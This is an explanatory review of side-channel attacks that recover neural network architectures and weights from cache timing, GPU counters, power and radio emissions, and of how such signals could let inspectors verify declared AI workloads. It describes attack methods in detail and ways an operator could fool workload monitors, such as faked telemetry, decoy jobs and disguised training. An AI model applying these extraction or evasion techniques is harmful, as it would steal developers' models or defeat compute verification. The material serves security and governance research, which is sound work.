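# Side-Channel Inference of Neural Network Workloads, as a Leak and as a Means of Verification

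## How computation shows in power, timing and radiation

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals something about it without being an intended output. Every processor draws a current that varies with its work, and the changing current produces a magnetic field around the chip and its cables. Its running time also varies with the work, as does its use of caches, small fast memories that other programs on the same machine may share. Someone who records these effects can sometimes infer the computation. Cryptographers have dealt with this problem since the 1990s, when researchers recovered secret keys from the timing and power draw of the devices that used them.

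Neural networks leak in the same way. A network's architecture is the type, size and connections of its layers, and its weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behaviour. Developers of commercial models often keep both secret, but security researchers have used side channels to recover architectures and, in some cases, weights. Researchers in AI governance have recently asked whether an inspector could use the same traces to check what a cluster of chips is running without trusting its owner or operator. Parties to agreed limits on training, such as those proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would need an outside check because they do not trust each other.

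### Arithmetic and memory

Most large networks run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips with thousands of arithmetic units and a bank of fast memory that supplies them with data. Either the arithmetic units or the memory can limit how fast a job runs. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a collection of GPU power recordings, lists the limits of NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. The chip can therefore do about 295 operations for each byte it fetches. The arithmetic units limit work that needs more operations per byte, which is called compute-bound. Work that needs fewer is memory-bound, because the arithmetic units are idle while data arrive.

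Inference, the running of a trained network, has a phase of each kind. A language model first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces its answer one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time (decode). With a 2,000-token prompt and two-byte weights, the chip can fetch each weight once in prefill and use it 2,000 times. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition, so prefill performs roughly 2,000 operations per byte. In decode the chip must fetch every weight again for each new token. Serving 32 users together gives 32 uses per fetch, or about 32 operations per byte, and the chip must also read each user's KV cache, a store of intermediate results from all the earlier tokens. The H100's balance point of 295 operations per byte lies between the two. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of this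 difference on an older NVIDIA chip, the A100, where the arithmetic cores were busier during prefill and memory traffic was heavier during decode.

The difference between prefill and decode also shows in power draw. *AIMeter* (2025) describes a test of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on an NVIDIA A800 in which peak power was nearly 90 watts higher in prefill than in decode. A request therefore tends to appear as a short burst of high power followed by a longer stretch at lower power.

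Training repeats a cycle called the training step. In the forward pass, the chip runs the network on a batch of examples and computes how wrong the outputs are. In the backward pass, it computes how a small change to each weight would alter that error; these values are the gradients. The optimizer update then uses the gradients to change the weights. For a typical layer, the forward pass takes one matrix multiplication and the backward pass takes two, so the recordings of Wang and colleagues show a short interval of high power followed by a longer, more uneven one. They recorded fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which has the same phases. With batches of ordinary size, both passes are compute-bound. The update does only a few operations on each number it fetches, so Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*,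 expect memory bandwidth to limit it. In their recordings, it appears as a brief, deep dip in power. Inference has neither a backward pass nor an update, and the dip turned out to be the most recognisable mark of training.

A large training run spreads each step over many GPUs, which have to exchange gradients before any of them can go on. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a high-power compute phase and a low-power communication phase that alternate about once a second. This rate, called the run's cadence, drifts because every step waits for the slowest GPU, and it differs a good deal between runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates 6.2 seconds per batch for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. "About once a second" is therefore a rule of thumb, and a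 detector built around it could search at the wrong frequency.

Inference is usually described as having no such regular rhythm, because serving software adds and removes requests at every decode step, which keeps changing the length of the steps. Kimpson and colleagues therefore assume in their simulation that decode power is noise over a broad band of frequencies. *LLM-PowerTrace* reports measurements that qualify this assumption. When Wang and colleagues held the number of requests in flight constant, the requests started together, finished at similar times and were replaced together, so power rose and fell with a period close to the time one request takes. Real traffic is less regular. With sparse or bursty arrivals, the GPUs dropped to idle between requests, and the range of power widened from about 20 watts to about 1,100. The pattern of users' requests affected the power trace more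 than any other factor Wang and colleagues varied, so what normal inference looks like depends partly on people outside the data centre.

### From switching to watts

The physical link between all this work and the supply current is the transistor. Each time a circuit changes state, charge flows from the supply. The standard law for such chips, from which Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, begin, is

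P = αCV²f + P_stat

P is the power the chip draws, in watts. C is the total capacitance of its logic, or the charge its circuits store per volt. α, the activity factor, is the fraction of that capacitance that switches in a clock cycle. V is the supply voltage, which is squared because a higher voltage both moves more charge and gives each unit of charge more energy. f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second. P_stat is static power, which the chip draws even when nothing switches.

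Much of the information leaks through α, which rises when more arithmetic units are active and so varies with the phases described above. α also depends on the numbers being processed, because a wire uses switching energy only when its value changes. Those numbers include the weights, so an attacker with a sensitive enough instrument might recover the weights as well as the layout of the layers.

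The law makes it easy to predict power from a known workload, but hard to infer a workload from its power. The operator chooses the clock speed (and with it the voltage), the numeric format and the data, while an outside meter registers only total power, so a little work at high energy per operation can draw the same power as a lot of work at low energy per operation. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026), training on one example at a time used under 1.3% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate but still drew around 60% of the power of training on 128 at a time, because moving data also takes energy. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) gives the same explanation for a laptop GPU and a small embedded module, on which average power hardly changed with the input even though prefill was compute-bound and decode memory-bound. Wang and colleagues also found that extra load raised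 power only until the GPU hit its limit, after which the work took longer.

So the amount of power drawn is a poor guide to how much arithmetic took place. The pattern of power use over time, including bursts, dips and the regular cycle of a training run, is more informative, but how much of it an observer can detect depends on where they measure.

### Three observers

A program on the same machine can read whatever the hardware and system software expose, including telemetry, the chip's own readings of power, temperature, clocks and memory use. On NVIDIA chips, telemetry updates some tens of times a second. Wang and colleagues caution that the built-in power sensors on the A100 and H100 sample only part of the running time and may average over a window, so they can miss short spikes. Even without telemetry, a program can time its own memory reads. If they slow down, another program has probably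 pushed its data out of a shared cache. None of this requires physical access to the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp stress a serious flaw for inspectors, which is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could invent them, or replay readings from permitted work while running something else.

A sensor near the hardware or clamped to it, such as an antenna beside the chip or a coil around a cable, does not rely on telemetry software. Gargiulo and Kulp placed a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field of the current passing through it, around the supply wires of a single NVIDIA H200 and took ten million samples a second. Most of the signal from AI work lay below 20 kilohertz, so they did not need the probe's full speed, but that range still extends hundreds of times beyond the reach of telemetry. The coil measures only one quantity, while telemetry supplies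 many. This particular coil also does not respond to steady current, so it registers changes in the power draw but not its absolute level. Someone also has to enter the server room to install it.

A meter on the building's supply, or on a rack of machines, is the easiest to install and guard, but it gives the least detail. Kimpson and colleagues assume it takes about ten samples a second, a millionth of the coil's rate, from a signal that power supplies have smoothed and mixed with everything else in the building. Individual layers and single requests can't be distinguished at that distance. Synchronised training can still be detected, because the power draw of thousands of GPUs rises and falls together and the swings add up. Scher and Thiergart cite the training of Llama 3.1 405B, during which power across the data centre jumped by tens of megawatts.

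*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists such analog sensors as one of six layers of checking, separate from security features inside the chips and from network taps. Taps copy the data that chips send one another, so they are not side channels.

### Attackers and inspectors

An attacker and a verifier can use the same trace for different purposes. The attacker wants the model's secrets or a user's text. The victim does not know about the attack and so makes no effort to disguise the signal, and the attacker can often practice on an identical chip. But the attacker needs fine detail, since a rough estimate of the weights may be of little use.

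An inspector (the verifier, in papers that call the operator the prover) wants to know one fact, such as whether a cluster declared for inference is also doing training, which is far less detailed than what an attacker wants. An inspector may also have rights that no attacker has, such as installing a meter, demanding a declaration of the work, or visiting. But the operator knows about the meter and may resist. Baker and colleagues want a check that works even against states determined to conceal a violation. They also want it to protect models, data and code from theft, so the inspector should ideally learn little beyond the one fact.

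Results therefore carry over only partly from one setting to the other. A successful attack proves that the signal contains the information when nobody interferes with it. Only an experiment that includes a capable operator rewriting the software to remove that information can test whether it remains.

### Two ways to recognise forbidden work

Scher and Thiergart, who work on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguish two ways an inspector can use a stream of sensor readings.

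In the classifier approach, which Scher and Thiergart call the default, the inspector runs many kinds of work on their own chips, labels each recording as permitted or forbidden, and trains a program to tell the two apart in readings from the operator's chips. Scher and Thiergart see two weaknesses. The operator's models, software or even chips may differ from those in the examples the program learned from, and the operator can imitate permitted work. In their illustrative example, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%. Slowing the training to match inference would double the time or the number of chips needed, which a government set on cheating might well accept.

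The signature check compares sensor readings with a recording of permitted work. To make the recording, inspectors get access to the operator's code for a limited period, confirm that the chips are running, for example, inference on a particular model, and record the sensor readings. Afterwards they look at the code again only if the readings depart from the recording or the operator introduces a new kind of work. Kimpson (2026) points out in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that the operator must make hidden training look like one specific declared workload, which is harder than making it look unlike training. The inspectors also don't need to guess in advance how the operator might cheat.

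This method requires access to some of the most sensitive code an AI developer or a government has, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site with restricted communication home. They also leave open how stable a signature is over time and how narrowly to define a workload, such as whether the same model served on 16 GPUs and on 128 would count as one signature or two. The method also depends on the quality of the original recording, which is made on the operator's machines. Their version differs less from workload classification than it sounds, since they would also train a classifier, but with labelled data from the monitored site. Kimpson's version fits a model to the declared work alone and flags whatever does not resemble it.

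Either way, researchers measure the detector by its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. They cut the signal into short windows (Kimpson's are five seconds long), and the detector scores each window and flags those above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of forbidden windows, or of whole forbidden runs, that it flags. The false-alarm rate is how often it flags permitted work, per window or per hour. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

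The unit in which a false-alarm rate is stated also matters. An hour holds 720 five-second windows, so a rate of 1% per window produces about seven false alarms an hour for one GPU and some 72,000 for a cluster of 10,000. For this reason, Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. Long training runs are easier to detect, because a run of several weeks contains hundreds of thousands of windows and the inspector needs to catch only a few. This advantage depends on misses being scattered at random, but an operator who has found a disguise that works will keep using it, so the misses will cluster.

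## Attack experiments through shared hardware: caches, counters and timing

An attacker who can run a program on the victim's machine needs no measuring equipment. Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one processor. The operating system keeps each customer's data private, but the programs share caches, so one program can measure how another slows it down or speeds it up.

A processor copies data and instructions from main memory into its cache in small blocks called lines. Reading a cached line is much faster than fetching it from main memory, so a program can time a read to tell whether the line was cached. Two widely used attacks, Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe, use this timing difference to spy on other programs.

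Flush+Reload requires the attacker and the victim to share some memory. They often do, because operating systems let programs share one copy of a library (a collection of ready-made functions). The attacker pushes one line of the library out of the cache, waits, and reads it again. If the read is fast, the victim has run that piece of code in the meantime, which brought the line back into the cache. Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. The attacker fills part of the cache with its own data, waits, and times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means the victim's code or data has displaced the attacker's. By repeating either procedure thousands of times, the attacker gets a record of when the victim ran a particular function.

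### From cache lines to layers

Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, used this record to work out the architecture of neural networks running on CPUs, which cloud services often used for inference at the time. Most of the work in such a network is matrix multiplication, and the layer sizes determine the matrix sizes. In a fully connected layer, where every input unit feeds every output unit, the software multiplies a matrix of inputs by a weight matrix with one row for each input unit and one column for each output unit. Each layer takes one multiplication, so counting multiplications gives the number of layers.

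A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Libraries usually rewrite this as a matrix multiplication too. The weight matrix has one row for each filter, so the attacker learns the number of filters from the number of rows. To find a filter's width, the attacker divides the number of rows in the input matrix by the number of filters in the previous layer and takes the square root.

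The sizes leak because libraries multiply large matrices in blocks that fit in the cache, working through the blocks in three nested loops. OpenBLAS, a popular open-source library, has public block sizes, so an attacker who counts the passes through a loop can estimate the matrix dimension that loop covers. The instructions that start the loops lie too close together in memory to watch directly, so Yan and colleagues instead watched one instruction in each of three functions that the loops call, two that copy blocks into place and one that multiplies them.

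Timing then refines the count. OpenBLAS divides the leftover rows equally between the last two passes, and a pass takes time in proportion to its size. If P is the block size, k the number of passes, and t_last and t_full the durations of the last pass and of a full one, the side of the matrix is

m = (k − 2) × P + 2 × (t_last / t_full) × P

If a full pass covers 500 rows and the last of six passes takes 60% as long, the last two passes cover 300 rows each, and the matrix has 4 × 500 + 2 × 300 = 2,600 rows.

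This fails for a side shorter than two blocks, where the attacker gets only a range. Yan and colleagues narrowed the range by using the fact that consecutive layers have to fit together. In one part of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 50 layers, the attack showed only that a side was between 524 and 1,536, while the matching side in the layer before was about 3,072. Shrinking an image between layers divides that side by the square of a whole number, and four is the only square that gives a result within the range. ResNet-50 also has shortcuts, connections that skip some layers and rejoin the main path later. These caused unusually long gaps between multiplications, because the processor must do an extra addition where the paths meet.

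With OpenBLAS, the attack cut the possible architectures of ResNet-50 from more than 10^46 to 512, and those of VGG-16, an older and simpler network, from more than 10^35 to 16. Intel's MKL library is closed-source, so Yan and colleagues had to reverse-engineer it with a debugger. It also handles small matrices differently from OpenBLAS. With MKL, the attack left 6,144 candidates for ResNet-50 and 64 for VGG-16.

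The huge starting numbers of candidates depend on the researchers' choice to consider 352 versions of each convolutional layer, and on their assumption that the attacker already knows the number and types of layers. The number of candidates left after the attack is more informative. Yan and colleagues estimate that training one candidate to see how well it matches takes hours to days, so an attacker could easily try 16 but would need large resources to try 6,144.

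Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, monitored a higher level of the software. Their attack, DeepRecon, used Flush+Reload on TensorFlow, Google's framework for building neural networks. TensorFlow has separate functions for different kinds of operation, and by recording which functions ran and in what order, they counted eight attributes of a network: its convolutional layers, fully connected layers, two kinds of pooling (which shrinks the image), two kinds of activation function, merges and bias additions. These counts don't give the sizes of the layers. But the CPU calls the functions even when another chip does the arithmetic, so Hong and colleagues expect the attack to work on networks that run on GPUs as well.

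Hong and colleagues tested their attack on 13 well-known image networks. After the attacker watched a single query, the operation counts were off by a total of 1.1 out of 62 for VGG-19 and 2.3 out of 173 for ResNet-50. They also trained a simple classifier to name the network from its counts. They stress that the best version was right every time, but average accuracy across their test splits was about 90% for naming the network and 99% for naming only its family.

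The attack could not recover weights, because the same instructions ran in the same way when Hong and colleagues changed the weights and inputs. They suspect that this limits every cache attack on instructions. The attack could detect training, which an inspector would want to know about. Only during training does TensorFlow call a particular function to compute gradients for bias terms, so an attacker who watches for this call can tell that training is under way and how many layers are being updated.

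Hong and colleagues also found a defence that exploits a limit of cache attacks, which detect that a function was called but not which process called it. When they trained a tiny network with one convolutional layer alongside ResNet-50, the errors in the attacker's counts rose from about 3 to more than 1,280, and each query took only a third longer.

### Counters on GPUs

These techniques do not transfer easily to GPUs. Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018), in *Rendered Insecure*, explain that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once through small caches, so an attacker can hardly tell which thread displaced a given line. They instead used totals that the chip's own software reported to any user: free memory, the time an operation took while the victim was also running, and performance counters, which count events such as memory reads and executed instructions.

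Their attacker was a program with ordinary user rights that shared an NVIDIA GPU with the victim, as might happen in a cloud. It collected the counters, and a classifier used them to infer part of the victim network's structure, such as the number of neurons in a particular layer, according to the researchers' university (UC Riverside, 2018). *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) notes that this result was partial, covering only the input layer. It adds that a follow-up by Wei and colleagues got further, with a shallow network, by slowing the victim down until there were enough samples for each operation.

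NVIDIA closed much of this channel. UC Riverside's *Discovering new type of vulnerabilities affecting Graphical Processing Units* (2020) mentions a security bulletin and a driver patch, and NVIDIA had told the researchers that the patch would let administrators block ordinary users from the counters. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) reports that on newer GPUs the counters are often disabled or open only to administrators, which makes the earlier attacks less practical.

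*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) also attacks networks on a GPU, but its attacker owns a device that contains the victim's network, such as a car's computer, and taps the wiring between the GPU, its memory and the CPU. The attacker sees which addresses the GPU reads and writes but not the data, so encrypting the data does not help. An earlier version, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), describes the method in detail.

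One convolutional layer can become ten or more separate GPU programs, and programs from different layers look alike. Hu and colleagues misidentified about 30% of the programs when they judged each one on its own. They then borrowed a method from speech recognition, which uses the surrounding sentence to identify an unclear word. The order of layers in a network provides similar context. For example, a fully connected layer rarely follows a convolutional one directly. Hu's team trained a model on thousands of randomly generated networks to use both the memory traffic and this context. To find which layers connect, they looked for one layer reading addresses that another had written.

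The error rate in the recovered layer sequence ranged from 1.7% for VGG-19 to 13.2% for NASNet, a much more complex network. Knowing the architecture also raised the success rate of a second attack from at most 25.5% to 75.9%. In that attack, someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network misclassify it. However, Hu and colleagues emulated the tap instead of physically tapping any wires. They used NVIDIA's profiling tool on a K40, an old data-centre GPU, and added random noise to the readings. Their results show what someone could do with such data, but not how hard it is to collect.

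### Power readings from software

Intel and AMD processors count the energy they use, and software can read these counters to manage power. Researchers showed that the counters leak secrets, and Linux now gives ordinary users a reading of zero. Cloud customers run software in isolated environments called containers, most commonly using Docker. Gao and colleagues found that a container could still read the true values in the version of Docker they tested. Their attacker runs in one container and the victim's network in another on the same machine. The attacker sends the network one batch of images and records the machine's energy use 1,000 times a second.

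At that rate some layers last only one or two samples, too short for earlier methods to separate. Gao and colleagues trained one model to label each sample with a layer type, and seven more to estimate settings such as filter size from the labelled stretches. The number of filters has too many possible values for a model to pick from a list, so they calculated it from an estimate of how many operations the layer had performed, which the energy trace tracks closely.

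They trained on recordings of 10,000 architectures and tested on 1,152 others. The recovered sequence of layers matched the true one with 99.75% accuracy, measured by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The layers' settings were recovered almost as accurately. Using the CPU's clock frequency, which ordinary users can read outside a container, gave an accuracy of 99.04%.

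The training and test networks came from the same mixture of VGG variants, ResNet variants and random networks, and Gao and colleagues recorded both sets on the same machine. In further tests on a different Intel processor, accuracy fell to 59.83%, though more training on recordings of 100 architectures from that processor brought it back to 97.55%. A web server running in a third container lowered accuracy by only about three points, but a program that kept the memory busy cut it to 46.71%. On Amazon's cloud, they confirmed that some rented machines expose the energy counters and that one recording had a similar shape to their own, but they did not run the whole attack there.

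Ryu and colleagues used the same kind of reading in an attack called Gamma-Knife, which identified filter sizes, the number of layers and activation functions with about 90% accuracy, according to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (Jap, Breier and colleagues, 2024). *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes a more worrying case, in which attackers used Intel's energy counters to recover a network's weights even though the network ran in an SGX enclave, a protected area of the processor meant to keep its contents secret from other software. The weights leaked through the activation function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. So the limit that Hong and colleagues met in the instruction cache does not apply to every channel that software can read.

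Chaudhuri and colleagues applied the method to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In their attack, the attacker and the victim rent separate slices of the same GPU. NVIDIA divides the computing units and memory between slices, but the power and temperature sensors measure the whole card, and any user can query them. They recorded seven readings a second for two minutes from an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU. In earlier tests on a laptop GPU, power had climbed in steps as the network produced each word, because its input grew longer with each one.

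A classifier then identified a language model's family from four possibilities, including Google's T5 and models from Meta, with 89% accuracy on average and 95% at best. For vision models, the average was about 85%. Once the family was known, the classifier identified the number of attention heads (parallel units in each layer that relate words to one another) or the number of layers with 100% accuracy. Other jobs on the same GPU made little difference.

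The 100% figure comes from short lists, with four T5 models to choose from and only two from Meta. The classifier had also trained on other recordings of the same models on the same card. Chaudhuri and colleagues defend this by noting that the most downloaded transformers share a small set of layouts, which is a fair argument for open models but doesn't cover private ones. The largest language model they list has about 3 billion weights, and all the language models listed use an older design with separate halves for reading and writing text.

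They also trained a copy of a translation model with the leaked number of layers and heads, and its output closely matched the original's. This doesn't show how much the leak helped, because they compared only copies with the right number of layers and heads, and the score hardly changed when they varied a setting the attack had not recovered. When they reported the problem, NVIDIA replied that customers should disable telemetry in security-sensitive uses, including GPUs divided into slices.

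### What the accuracies depend on

All these experiments favoured the attacker. Only one victim network ran at a time, and in most cases the attacker knew the software, down to the library version, and could practise on the same machine beforehand. Several of the highest scores are for identifying the victim from a set of known networks, which is much easier than describing an unfamiliar one. Except in the work of Hu and colleagues, the attacker's code also had to run on the victim's machine. That is realistic for a small model in a shared cloud, but a large training run fills whole machines, leaving no capacity on them for a stranger to rent.

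The experiments show that seven power readings a second, from a sensor shared by every customer on the card, are enough to tell several models apart, even with other jobs running. Whatever the exact accuracy, a company that wants to protect a model has good reason to close the channel.

An inspector is in a worse position than the attackers because the operator controls the machine and could fake its readings, as Gargiulo and Kulp warn. The cache attacks don't depend on reported readings, but they depend on the operator's choice of software. Flush+Reload detects the use of a function only if the operator uses the shared copy of the library. An operator who wanted to hide training could compile a private copy of the gradient function, and the inspector's program would detect nothing. The operator could also run decoys, as Hong and colleagues did with a single-layer network.

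An inspector can therefore conclude almost nothing from a side channel that shows no sign of forbidden training. A blocked channel isn't evidence of guilt either, since security researchers recommend that every operator restrict access to readings and add noise to them. Signs of forbidden training are stronger evidence, because an operator has little reason to fake them. Detecting a gradient function on a machine declared for inference would be a good reason to look closer.

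These methods would also cost an honest operator something, because an inspector who used them would learn the layout of the model.

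## Attack experiments with power and electromagnetic sensors

An attacker who cannot run a program on the victim's machine can put a power or electromagnetic sensor near it. The operator cannot fake the sensor's readings by rewriting a driver, so these experiments are more useful to inspectors than the cache and counter attacks.

Researchers have used power and electromagnetic sensors to recover both the architectures and the weights of neural networks. To recover an architecture, they read the order of the layers from the shape of the signal, which can take only one run of the network. To recover weights, they look for much smaller variations that depend on the numbers in the calculation and show up only in statistics over thousands or millions of runs. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) review both kinds of attack in *SoK* and point out that the attacks depend heavily on the hardware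 and that studies make different assumptions about what the attacker can do. Accuracy on one chip is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on another.

### Layers from a power cable

A GPU runs each step of a network, such as a convolution or an activation function, as a separate program, and finishes one before starting the next. Between programs it is briefly idle and its current drops sharply. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recorded these drops at 47,000 samples a second with a three-dollar magnetic sensor placed within a few millimetres of the GPU's power cable. The signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but hardly at all on the values of the numbers being processed.

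They needed labelled examples to turn the signal into a list of layers, so they ran 500 networks on their own GPU, some random and some variants of VGG and ResNet, while the software logged when each step began. The software and the sensor ran on different clocks, so they started every run with a short burst of heavy work and used its spike to align the two records. They then trained a recurrent neural network to label every sample with a type of step. The network read the signal in both directions, so it could use what came before and after each sample.

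On an NVIDIA Titan V, about 97% of the labels were right for networks outside the training set. This average overstates accuracy on other steps, because convolutions made up three quarters of the samples and the classifier almost never missed them. Short steps were harder to identify. Only 37% of the samples labelled as average pooling were actually average pooling. The recovered sequence of steps was exactly right for 40 of the 64 test networks. Across all 64, the recovered sequences needed about 12 corrections per 100 steps to match the true ones.

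The attacker also needs the size of each layer. Maia and colleagues trained a separate small network to estimate each setting, such as filter width or number of filters, from the signal of the step and the one after it. They included the next step because the work it does grows with the previous step's output. But these estimates can contradict one another. One layer might appear to produce 250 channels (stacked images, one per filter) while the next appears to accept 262. To remove the contradictions, they used integer programming, a method for finding the best whole numbers that obey a set of rules. If x\*ᵢ is the estimate of setting i and xᵢ the final value, the program minimises

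Σ (xᵢ − x\*ᵢ)²

subject to the rule that each layer's output must fit the next layer's input. In the example, the closest pair that fits is 256 and 256. Another rule ties image sizes to filter widths. A filter three pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time over a 32-pixel image with a one-pixel border gives a 32-pixel output, while a five-pixel filter would give 30. Yan and colleagues had used the same kind of fit between layers to narrow down their cache measurements, but integer programming applies it to the whole network at once. The estimates for convolutional layers were 96–97% accurate on average.

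As a further check, Maia and colleagues used the recovered layouts to build copies of seven networks and trained them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The copies scored about as well as the originals, but this is weak evidence that the layouts were right. The original ResNets ranged from 18 to 101 layers and all scored between 90.9% and 92.8%, so a copy missing dozens of layers might have done about as well.

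The attacker needs a GPU like the victim's to collect training data. Training on one GTX 1080 and testing on another in a different computer lowered accuracy by only about two points from the Titan V result. When the training data did not include the victim's GPU model, accuracy ranged from 61% for a GTX 960, the oldest card in the comparison, to 94% for a GTX 1080, which had closely related cards in the data.

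### Layers from another room

The magnetic field around a cable fades within centimetres, but a GPU also radiates radio waves, which travel much further. Its memory clock and voltage regulators give off steady waves, and memory traffic changes their strength, much as sound does in AM radio. Each type of layer reads and writes memory in its own pattern, so the waves' strength varies differently for each type.

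Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *CLAIRVOYANCE*, used this effect on an NVIDIA RTX 2080, which emits a strong signal near 1,700 megahertz, an eighth of its memory's transfer rate. Manufacturers vary the clock frequency slightly to limit interference, which spreads the signal over a range of frequencies. Liang and colleagues measured this variation on a GPU of their own and reversed it in the recording. This made the outlines of the layers recognisable again in a trace taken two metres away through an office wall. They identified the layers by features such as the arc-shaped outline of a convolution, then estimated each layer's settings from its duration. This worked because designers use few settings in practice. For example, most filters are three, five or seven pixels wide.

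Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, automated the reading of the signals and extended the attack's range. Their attack, ModelSpy, uses an antenna and a software-defined radio, a receiver that does most of its signal processing in software. The equipment fits in a 20-litre backpack. They tuned the radio to 5 gigahertz, just below the main Wi-Fi band, and reduced the recording to 10,000 samples a second.

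Learning from a radio signal this faint requires a lot of training data, and aligning antenna recordings with the layers by hand would have taken too long. Xiao and colleagues instead used NVIDIA's profiling software on their own GPUs to record memory traffic, which rises and falls with the radio signal and comes with exact labels. They trained their model on memory traces of 2,300 architectures, then fine-tuned it on antenna recordings of 260 more. Training on the memory traces first raised its accuracy from 92.5% to 97.6%.

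The test covered 260 unfamiliar architectures on five gaming cards from NVIDIA's RTX 30 and 40 series, with the antenna a metre away. The model gave the right layer type for 97.6% of the moments in the recording and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right. As with the cable sensor, long layers dominate the first figure. The recovered sequence needed about 14 corrections per 100 layers, and about 20 for ResNet-101, which has many layers and shortcuts between them. The method of Maia and colleagues, retrained on the same radio signals, needed 49.

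Xiao and colleagues tested one of the cards, an RTX 3060 Ti, at different distances. Layer accuracy was still about 87% at five metres but only 42% at seven. Walls had much less effect, with accuracy around 96% through wood, glass or concrete and 97% without a wall. A Wi-Fi router a metre from the victim's computer lowered accuracy by nearly nine percentage points.

Accuracy fell further when Xiao and colleagues changed the software or hardware. An attack model trained on networks running in PyTorch, a popular neural network framework, was only 67% accurate when the victim used TensorFlow, although training on both frameworks brought accuracy back to 95%. When the attacker trained on a card from one generation and attacked a card from the other, accuracy averaged 70.5%. The attack model also cannot recognise layer types or settings that were absent from its training data, such as filters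 with an even width. The tests included transformers, but for large language models the researchers show only that the repeating blocks are visible in the signal.

### Recovering a weight by correlation

Two networks with the same architecture but different weights produce almost the same sequence of layers, so none of this reveals the weights. The weights affect the signal through the activity factor. On many simple chips, the wires that carry data return to zero before each new number, so the power rises with the number of 1-bits in that number, called its Hamming weight.

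Correlation power analysis, a technique from attacks on encryption, uses this dependence to test guesses about a secret weight. The attacker knows the inputs and records the signal each time the chip multiplies one of them by the weight. For every possible weight, the attacker calculates how many 1-bits each product would have. The guess whose predictions best match the readings is probably the true weight. The attacker measures the match by correlation, which is 1 when predictions and readings rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 when they are unrelated.

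Suppose the inputs are 1 to 5 and the attacker knows the weight is either 3 or 5. The products are below, with their binary forms in brackets.

| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | 1-bits | Product if the weight is 5 | 1-bits | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 6 (110) | 2 | 10 (1010) | 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 12 (1100) | 2 | 20 (10100) | 2 | 2.2 |
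| 5 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 | 3.9 |

The correlation between predictions and readings is about 0.99 for a weight of 3 and 0.21 for a weight of 5, so the weight is 3. The third reading is the strongest evidence against 5, because the prediction for that weight jumps to 4 while the reading stayed at 2.0.

Five readings are enough here because the noise is tiny. In a real chip, thousands of other circuits switch at the same moment, and the effect of one number may be far smaller than the noise. Averaging over many runs reveals the effect, so researchers usually measure an attack's difficulty by the number of traces (recordings of single runs) it needs. The readings in this example also can't distinguish a weight of 3 from a weight of 6, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. Real attacks need a further measurement to separate such pairs.

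The method is practical because the attacker can test weights one at a time. Two 16-bit weights have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, but guessing them separately takes only about 131,000 trials. The attacker could not separate the weights this way with a sensor that responded only to a final result of the whole network.

### Microcontrollers

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, applied the technique to neural networks on an 8-bit Atmel and a 32-bit ARM microcontroller, small processors like those in household devices. They opened the Atmel's package and held an electromagnetic probe close to the chip.

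Such a chip performs operations one at a time, so much of the network's architecture was visible by eye. Batina and colleagues could count the neurons from a single trace because multiplications and activation functions look different. They identified the activation function by its running time, which on the Atmel chip was about 6 microseconds for ReLU and about 190 for sigmoid.

The attack recovered the weights by correlation. The chip stored each product as a floating-point number, with separate parts for the sign, the power of two and the binary digits. Batina and colleagues recovered the digits first, then the sign and the power of two, which distinguishes weights such as 3 and 6 that have the same digits. They searched only weights between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, and used 1,000 traces per experiment. One attempt gave 0.890625 for a true weight of 0.89. Unlike an encryption key, which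 is useless unless exact, a network still works when its weights are slightly wrong.

Layer boundaries were hard to see in the trace, so they also used correlation to find them. If a neuron's signal matches predictions from the network's inputs, it belongs to the same layer as the neurons already recovered. If it matches predictions from those neurons' outputs, it belongs to the next layer. Once the attacker knows a layer's weights, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs needed to attack the next layer. The attack works through the network in order, and the effort required grows in proportion to the network's size.

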